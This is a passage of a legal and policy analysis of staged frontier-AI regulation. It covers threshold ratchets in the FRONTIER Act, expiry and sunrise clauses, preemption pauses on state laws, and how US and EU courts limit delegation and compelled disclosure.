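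The strictness of the first rules also affected who looked for evidence. If NIH had done nothing, the strict rules would have stayed, so biologists who wanted easier rules had a reason to support research into the risks. A company facing a weak first rule has no such reason. In the two-year illustration, an early duty that the committee could drop after a year led to a smaller loss than waiting (1.15 compared with 1.5). The guidelines are close to a real example of this option.

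Some critics at the time objected that the biologists judging the risk were the ones who wanted to do the experiments. The concern was fair, and NIH partly addressed it in 1978 by adding more members of the public to its advisory committee. The objection is stronger for AI, because the people with the best evidence may also own shares in the companies developing it.

A larger problem is that frontier models change every few months. K-12 stayed much the same from year to year, so a reassuring experiment in 1977 was still informative in 1980. If a model passed a good test, the Office could relax a rule for that model, but it would have much less reason to relax it for the model's successors.

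### Thresholds that can only rise

The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would allow the Under Secretary to "increase" the computing threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue and spending thresholds, but not to lower any of them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons.

There is a sensible case for raising the thresholds, since models well behind the frontier will exceed 10^26 operations as chips get cheaper, and inflation will push companies over the revenue limits. A power to lower the thresholds could bring many smaller companies under the bill without a vote in Congress, so allowing only increases gives those companies some assurance and probably makes the bill easier to pass.

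But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to set the thresholds so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to *lower* a computing threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and a year later developers need only a third as much computing to reproduce it. A model with the same ability then takes 5 × 10^25 operations, and the bill no longer covers it. The Under Secretary could describe this problem in the published review but would have no power to correct it.

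The ratchet also prevents officials from correcting a mistaken increase. If one Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and a model at 5 × 10^26 then caused a disaster, the next Under Secretary apparently could not restore the original threshold, and only Congress could. An official who disliked the law could raise the threshold enough to exempt most developers, although a court might strike down an increase that ignored the bill's criteria.

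Ratchets can also work the other way, as in Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, which says new standards must never reduce the public's margin of safety. Schrepel (2026) objects to both kinds in *Adaptive Regulation*, arguing that a law regulators can only tighten risks over-regulation, and one they can only relax may lead to capture by industry. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception. Governments have used its adjustments almost entirely to tighten limits, but the evidence kept supporting this, and the treaty exempted essential uses.

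The EU's AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold of 10^25 operations to reflect the state of the art, and either Parliament or the Council can veto the change, normally within three months. Congress could copy this, or let the Under Secretary move the threshold within a fixed range, say from 10^25 to 10^27. With a fixed range, small companies would know the lowest threshold that might apply to them, and the Under Secretary could still correct a mistake.

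### Arguments for and against expiry clauses

An expiry clause does more than the other tools to make a legislature review a law. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that legislatures should generally prefer temporary laws when responding to newly recognized risks. A legislature knows least about a risk when it first acts, and a temporary law lets it decide again after seeing the results. If the first law was a mistake, it expires without a majority having to repeal it.

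Frazier makes a similar case for AI. His example of an outdated rule is a requirement that truck drivers put warning triangles on the road when they stop. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, and some unions want to keep the rule. He thinks an end date can also persuade doubtful legislators to support a bold measure, because they expect to review it later. To make that review useful, he wants lawmakers to set objective criteria in advance and have outside researchers, such as the new AI centers at law schools, evaluate the law before the vote on renewing it.

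One objection is that a renewal date attracts lobbyists. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Each extension gave companies a reason to lobby and legislators a reason to welcome it. Gersen replied that a benefit lasting a few years is worth less than a permanent one, so interest groups should spend less to get it. This is plausible for a single vote, but less so for a series of votes that an industry expects to win.

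Good laws can also lapse because of gridlock. A federal program that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists expired on 28 July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection prevented a quick vote in the Senate, and the program still had no legal authority two years later. A renewal of an AI law could meet the same obstacle. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

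Companies may also invest less in complying with a law that might end soon. Frazier acknowledges that a vague expiry clause leaves them guessing how far to adjust. Suppose a developer can meet a monitoring duty by hiring contractors for $3 million a year, or by building its own system for $10 million plus $1 million a year. The law lasts three years, and renewal would add five more. If *q* is the probability of renewal, the expected costs in millions of dollars are

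contractors: 9 + 15*q*

own system: 13 + 5*q*.

The developer saves money by building the system only if *q* is above 0.4. It would clearly build the system under a permanent law, but would use temporary staff instead if the law seemed likely to lapse. That prospect would also discourage people from starting businesses to verify AI safety.

A legislature can reduce these problems by changing what happens when it does nothing. The Commission's power to adjust the AI Act's threshold lasts five years, then renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on its use of the power beforehand, which gives legislators a regular occasion to end it, but the power doesn't lapse just because they are deadlocked. Automatic renewal seems better for a safety duty. An ordinary expiry clause suits an unusually intrusive power better, such as an emergency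 order to stop using a model, because the official should have to justify every extension.

Frazier would pair expiry clauses with "sunrise" clauses, under which a law takes effect only once the regulator has shown it can enforce the law. He points to California's privacy agency, which fell behind on its rulemaking deadlines. A court then delayed enforcement of the rules. But a sunrise clause also needs a final date for the law to take effect, or an agency without money or staff could delay it indefinitely.

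### Three-year pauses on state laws

Some recent American proposals set an expiry date for the preemption of state law rather than for a safety duty. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which Obernolte and Trahan took the FRONTIER Act, would have overridden any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models. According to the official *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the preemption would have ended three years after enactment. States could still have enforced general laws, court-made law on harm and liability, and laws on how people use AI.

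Dean Ball, who helped write the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, drafted an earlier version of the idea. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) calls it a "learning period". For three years, states could not adopt or enforce new obligations on how developers build, train, evaluate or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, required disclosures and mental health. During that time, developers spending at least $1 billion on AI research over 36 months would have to publish a safety framework. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users, some of whom might be children, would have to publish a description of how their models should behave. Both duties would continue after the learning period ended.

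The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause repeats much of Ball's wording, but leaves out the end date.

| | Ball's draft | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws affected | New duties on model developers in four areas | Laws that target model development | New duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Three years | Three years | No end date |
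| If Congress later does nothing | States regain their powers | States regain their powers | Preemption continues |

An end date changes who needs a majority in Congress. Under the two drafts, developers that wanted to keep a single national rule would need a majority to extend it, which would give them a reason to accept a better federal law before the three years ran out. Under the FRONTIER Act, the states would need a majority to end the national rule.

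Supporters of a pause argue that early state laws could conflict and lock in bad practices, and that small companies are least able to follow fifty sets of rules. Ball's draft adds that detailed regulation of a young technology is premature, and that courts can handle avoidable harm under the ordinary duty of reasonable care. A three-year pause gives enough time to see what models do in practice, and is short enough that the states would lose little if the federal approach failed.

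That last point is weaker for frontier AI than for most industries, since three years covers many generations of models. The word "learning" is also an overstatement, because the section that creates the period neither requires anyone to study its effects nor sets a test for ending or extending it. Developers' safety frameworks would provide information about catastrophic risk, but little about discriminatory hiring software or unfair prices. The pause would also remove a source of evidence, because the best way to learn whether a rule works is often to compare places that have it with places that don't. Frazier himself suggests that evaluators could turn state laws into real experiments.

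A better version would exempt a few states that agreed to have their laws evaluated, and would name a body to report six months before the end date. Congress could ignore the report, but it would at least have evidence to learn from.

Experience with a similar law suggests that the end date might not hold. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, partly to let a young industry grow. It extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. An AI pause could also become permanent if the industry became used to it.

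It could also end suddenly, because the legislators who make the bargain may not be in office to renew it. The Great American draft appeared in June 2026, when Republicans controlled Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and took full control of six more states. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, expects the result to disrupt Republican plans to override state AI laws. Lau and colleagues think the states may now move faster than Congress, in which case a pause would block more laws and more people would fight it.

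### Adaptive regulation and legal certainty

In a general theory of laws that change, Schrepel contrasts "future-proof" laws, whose drafters use broad language in the hope of covering future developments, with adaptive laws, whose drafters expect to be wrong and plan for corrections. His main example is the AI Act, whose first draft sorted AI systems by purpose. Even read broadly, that draft could not fit ChatGPT into one category, because ChatGPT did medical, creative and programming work. Schrepel argues that legislators could add rules for general-purpose models only because the act had not yet passed.

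He then examined eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 using 14 criteria, in four groups:

- what regulators monitor, and whether they get the data quickly and in a form that computers can read
- what prompts a review, and whether the review is compulsory
- which parts of the law can change, by what procedure and in which direction
- who proposes changes, who is consulted and whether anyone estimates the effects first

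Nearly all of the eight laws had scheduled reviews, typically every three to five years. The AI Act also requires yearly reviews of its prohibited practices and its list of high-risk uses. But only the AI Act and the Chips Act defined proper indicators for judging whether the law was working, and only the Digital Services Act gave regulators data in close to real time. Only the Commission could formally start a revision of any of the laws, so a national regulator that noticed a problem had to persuade the Commission to act.

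These criteria are useful, but they measure whether a law *can* change, not whether it changes well. The AI Act does well on several of them, yet its first major revision, the 2026 omnibus, went through the ordinary legislative process. The omnibus mainly postponed duties because standards and guidelines were late, a delay that better monitoring of AI would not have prevented.

Schrepel wants to base adaptive laws on complexity science, the study of systems such as ecosystems and financial markets, in which many parts interact and a small change can have a large effect. This is a good reason to distrust long-range predictions about AI. It is also a reason to be cautious about revising rules often, because a small change to a rule could have large unintended effects.

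The usual objection to adaptive regulation is that people need to know what the law requires in time to obey it. A developer may need a year to build a testing program, so if the rules change every six months, the developer will always be complying with an old version. Frequent changes also favor large companies, which can afford lawyers to follow them, and give officials more chances to punish a company they dislike. Schrepel accepts much of this. He warns that a power to change rules at will would threaten legal certainty and allow arbitrary enforcement, so he wants firm limits on how rules can be changed.

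The FRONTIER Act puts two useful limits on changes to its thresholds. A change could not take effect until 180 days after the final rule was published, and it would apply only to later obligations. That delay is reasonable for changing which companies the law covers, but too long for replacing a safety test that developers have learned to cheat. The Sample Act could therefore let the Institute replace a test on 30 days' notice and let the Office move the computing threshold on 180 days' notice. The legislature would still decide whether a developer needs approval before a release.

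## What courts allow a legislature to leave for later

A staged law is easier to challenge in court than a finished one, because other people write much of its substance after the legislature has voted. Under the Sample Act, the Office decides whether a risk warrants regulation, the Institute writes the standard, and a private verifier judges whether a developer meets it. A developer that loses at any of these steps can argue that the legislature could not lawfully delegate the decision, or that the body that made the decision misread the act. Opponents of the mercury standards won with the second argument in *Michigan v. EPA*.

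### Delegation to agencies and private bodies

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not hand it over. Congress may let an agency fill in details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", meaning it makes clear what policy the agency must pursue and where the agency's power ends.

The main recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). It concerned a statute that makes phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Challengers objected that the statute sets no maximum and requires only that the money be "sufficient". The Court upheld the scheme six to three, reasoning that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, since nobody who asked for sufficient food for five people would expect 500 boxes of pizza.

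The decision is encouraging for staged laws because Congress had described the subsidized service as an "evolving level" that the agency should update as technology advances. The Court accepted this because the agency could still fund only services that were essential, affordable and widely used. It also noted that only two statutes had ever failed the test, both in 1935. But an agency needs more guidance for decisions that affect the whole economy than for narrow technical ones, and some rules for frontier models could have that broader effect.

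The same case also considered whether an agency can use help from a private body. A private company, owned by an association of phone carriers, estimates the fund's costs and revenue, and the agency uses these estimates to set the payments. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. In 1940 it allowed coal companies to propose prices that an agency could approve, reject or change. The phone fund was like the 1940 arrangement. The challengers complained that the agency rubber-stamped the estimates, but the Court held that it doesn't matter how often an agency disagrees, as long as nothing takes effect without its approval.

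A drafter should therefore state the aim, list the factors that count, and have a public official make the final decision. Google's plan for a private regulator, for example, is probably safe only if no standard is binding until the federal agency approves it. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, added that giving such powers to independent agencies raises a separate constitutional problem. The FRONTIER Act should avoid that problem because it gives its powers to officials in the Commerce Department.

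### Who decides what unclear words mean

For forty years, U.S. courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may not defer to an agency just because the text is ambiguous. Judges still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices more leniently.

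Congress can still leave the meaning of a term to an agency, but it must do so in the statute. One of the Court's examples is a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term the regulator defines in its own rules. Congress can also use a flexible word such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", as in the mercury provision the Court cited. Given what happened to that provision, expressly letting the agency define the term looks safer than using a flexible word.

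The ruling matters especially for laws that officials are supposed to revise. Judges may still consult an agency's interpretation of a statute, which they find most useful if the agency adopted it early and kept to it. If an agency changed its interpretation of "loss of control" every year as models changed, judges would give the latest version little weight. The statute should therefore explicitly authorize the agency to update the definition.

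### New powers from old statutes

The Clean Power Plan, a 2015 EPA rule on carbon dioxide from power plants, would have shifted some electricity production from coal to cleaner sources. EPA based the rule on section 111 of the Clean Air Act, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) that Congress had not authorized this shift. The opinion, as quoted by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), requires an agency to point to "clear congressional authorization" in certain extraordinary cases, such as this one, where EPA had claimed a transformative new power under an old statute.

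This rule is called the major questions doctrine, and its scope is uncertain. The Cato Institute's *West Virginia v. EPA* interprets the decision as a warning against novel uses of old statutes, but criticizes it for giving lower courts little guidance.

The doctrine is a reason to regulate AI through a new law, since an official who tried to license frontier models under an old export or consumer-protection statute would be open to challenge. The FRONTIER Act would probably survive such a challenge, because it expressly allows the Secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A staged law should likewise name the strongest measure it allows, even if that measure is years away, because a general power to "take appropriate steps" might not support a ban on releases.

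Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that this doctrine and the end of deference already meet the Court's concerns about broad delegation, which would explain why the old "intelligible principle" test survived. If so, most lawsuits over a federal AI law will probably be about what Congress authorized rather than whether it could authorize it.

### Three clauses of the FRONTIER Act

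No court has ruled on clauses like these for AI, so what follows is inference from the cases.

The power to change the thresholds looks safest. The bill from the U.S. House of Representatives expressly gives this power to the Under Secretary and sets criteria for using it, which is close to the "evolving level" that the Court accepted in 2025. Few people could sue over an increase, since it only frees companies from duties. The clause in the July text mistakenly refers to lettered subsections of a section whose definitions are numbered. A judge would probably overlook this error, but Congress should fix it.

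The private verifier's finding also looks fairly safe as written, mainly because it has so little effect. Only the Secretary can stop a release.

Clause 4 of the Sample Act is more exposed because a private body decides whether a developer may release its model. Its defenders could reply that a licensed verifier, unlike the coal producers of 1936, does not compete with the companies it judges. That might persuade a court, but a small change would avoid the argument:

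> 4. Starting six months after the standard appears, a large developer shall not release a new frontier model until the Office has approved its safeguards under the standard. The Office shall decide within 30 days of receiving a report from an independent verification organization.

The Office could accept the verifier's finding nearly every time, though it would need enough staff to read the reports. If it missed the 30-day deadline, the act could allow the release after the 60-day test in clause 5. That would be better than treating the Office's silence as approval, which would let a private finding take effect without any official's decision.

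"Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" is the most open to legal challenge of the three. It probably gives enough guidance to be constitutional, since the Court has upheld phrases as loose as "public interest" when the rest of the statute gave them content. The greater risk is that judges will decide what it means. The bill defines the phrase as benefits outweighing risk and does not expressly let the Under Secretary define it further. A verifier that lost its license because a model fell short could ask a court to decide whose benefits count, and the court would not have to defer to the Under Secretary's view. The Under Secretary may set minimum requirements for assessments, which might settle part of the question. It would be safer to add "as further defined by regulation" and a list of factors.

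### When a duty to disclose compels speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Since a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, courts have generally let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion.

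In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that it was probably unconstitutional for California to make large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court reasoned that the reports made companies take positions on contested subjects. Weeks earlier, the same court had blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the businesses would have given these assessments only to the state.

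The frontier AI laws are easier to defend because they concern physical and financial harm from a company's own product, not its views on what other people may say. Incident reports and test results are mostly factual. A requirement to summarize catastrophic risk is more open to challenge, because it calls for a judgment that experts dispute, and a developer that considers the risk imaginary could object to writing about it. California's S.B. 53 may benefit here from its vagueness, since it lets each company describe its approach in its own words.

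The FRONTIER Act has its own weak point because it would require a very large developer to post the verifier's report, and therefore someone else's criticism of the developer, on its website. The government could inform the public just as well by publishing the report itself.

### Lawsuits over state AI laws

No court appears to have ruled on the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois by early December 2026. Two of the three don't take effect until January.

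The closest case concerns another California law, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The AI company xAI asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it compels speech and gives away trade secrets. The court refused, and xAI appealed to the court that decided *X Corp.* Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state defended the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency. Because a description of training data is more factual than an assessment of risk, a victory for xAI would be a bad sign for the frontier laws, but a victory for California would do less to settle whether they are constitutional. The trade-secret argument matters less for the frontier laws, which let companies redact what they publish.

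In October, Bilyk (2026) reported in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* on another suit, which challenges a California law on social media warnings. This comparison is more distant because a warning label carries the state's message, while a company writes its own frontier AI framework.

The federal government may also sue through the task force that President Trump ordered in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, by The Advocates, a small advocacy group, predicts that safety laws such as S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act will be most open to challenge. Challengers are likely to argue that these laws burden trade between states, which the Constitution leaves mainly to Congress. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that many state AI bills impose costs outside the state that far outweigh the benefits within it. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz,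 a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

The argument has some force, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the pork sold there came from other states. The three frontier laws are also nearly identical, so a developer can meet most of their duties with one set of documents. That could change if more states pass their own versions, and CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

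State constitutions place separate limits on state agencies. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down New York City's ban on large sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. New York's new AI office can write rules, and a company could try the same argument if those rules went much beyond the RAISE Act.

### What EU legislators must decide themselves

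Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, EU legislators may let the Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The law itself must contain the essential elements and define the aims, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power.

The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in a 2012 case about sea patrols, decided under an older version of the rule. The Council had used a delegated power to let border guards stop ships, search them and take the people on board to another country. The court annulled the measure because only the legislature could make the political choices it involved and authorize such serious interference with people's rights.

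The Commission's power to change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations probably passes this test, since the act itself describes the models it is meant to cover. If the Commission raised the threshold so high that it covered no models, it would in effect repeal part of the act, and a court should object. A Commission measure that fixed how much catastrophic risk Europeans must accept would be much more vulnerable to challenge, because that is a political choice. The main obstacle to using a private verifier would be a 1958 ruling that forbids giving private bodies broad discretion, so the verifier would need precise criteria.

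Private bodies write harmonised standards and companies may ignore them, but the Court of Justice held in 2016 that they are part of EU law. In that case, a builder had sued the supplier of crushed rock that swelled under an Irish building and damaged it. The court reasoned that the Commission requests and supervises the standards, and that publishing a reference to one gives it legal effects. In 2024 the court ruled that the public interest required the Commission to release several toy-safety standards it had refused to disclose, because people may need to read them to know what the law requires.

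These rulings make the standards more open to the public and to judges, but they also strengthen the complaint that private committees are writing law. The usual answer is that the Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard and that companies can prove compliance in another way. This answer is convincing for a standard on record-keeping but less so for one on how much bias a hiring system may have, because there the committee has to weigh people's rights.

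### How much detail to put in the statute

Congress could address all these risks by naming the test, the passing score and the penalty in the statute, which would leave developers with little to challenge except on free speech grounds. But it would have to pass another law each time developers learned to cheat the test. AEI favors mandated transparency as a starting point partly because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

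Under the case law, a legislature can safely leave the choice of test, the passing score and the exact computing threshold to an agency if the statute settles the aim, the companies covered, the factors that count and the strongest measure allowed. Those four items do not need to change every few months. The difficulty is mainly political, because legislators who agree on the word "acceptable" may not agree on a list of factors, and some may vote for the bill only because it is vague.

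A specific clause is probably worth the delay it causes, since a lawsuit over a vague one can take longer. The Supreme Court ruled on the Clean Power Plan seven years after EPA issued it, and the plan never took effect. During a lawsuit that long, companies would not know which safeguards they had to build.

A legislature should also specify what happens if a court strikes down one part of the law. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no such provision, and courts usually leave the rest of a statute in force. If a court removed the verification duty, the ban on state verification laws could survive, and nobody could require an outside assessment. Congress could prevent this by providing that preemption ends on any subject where a court strikes down the federal duty.
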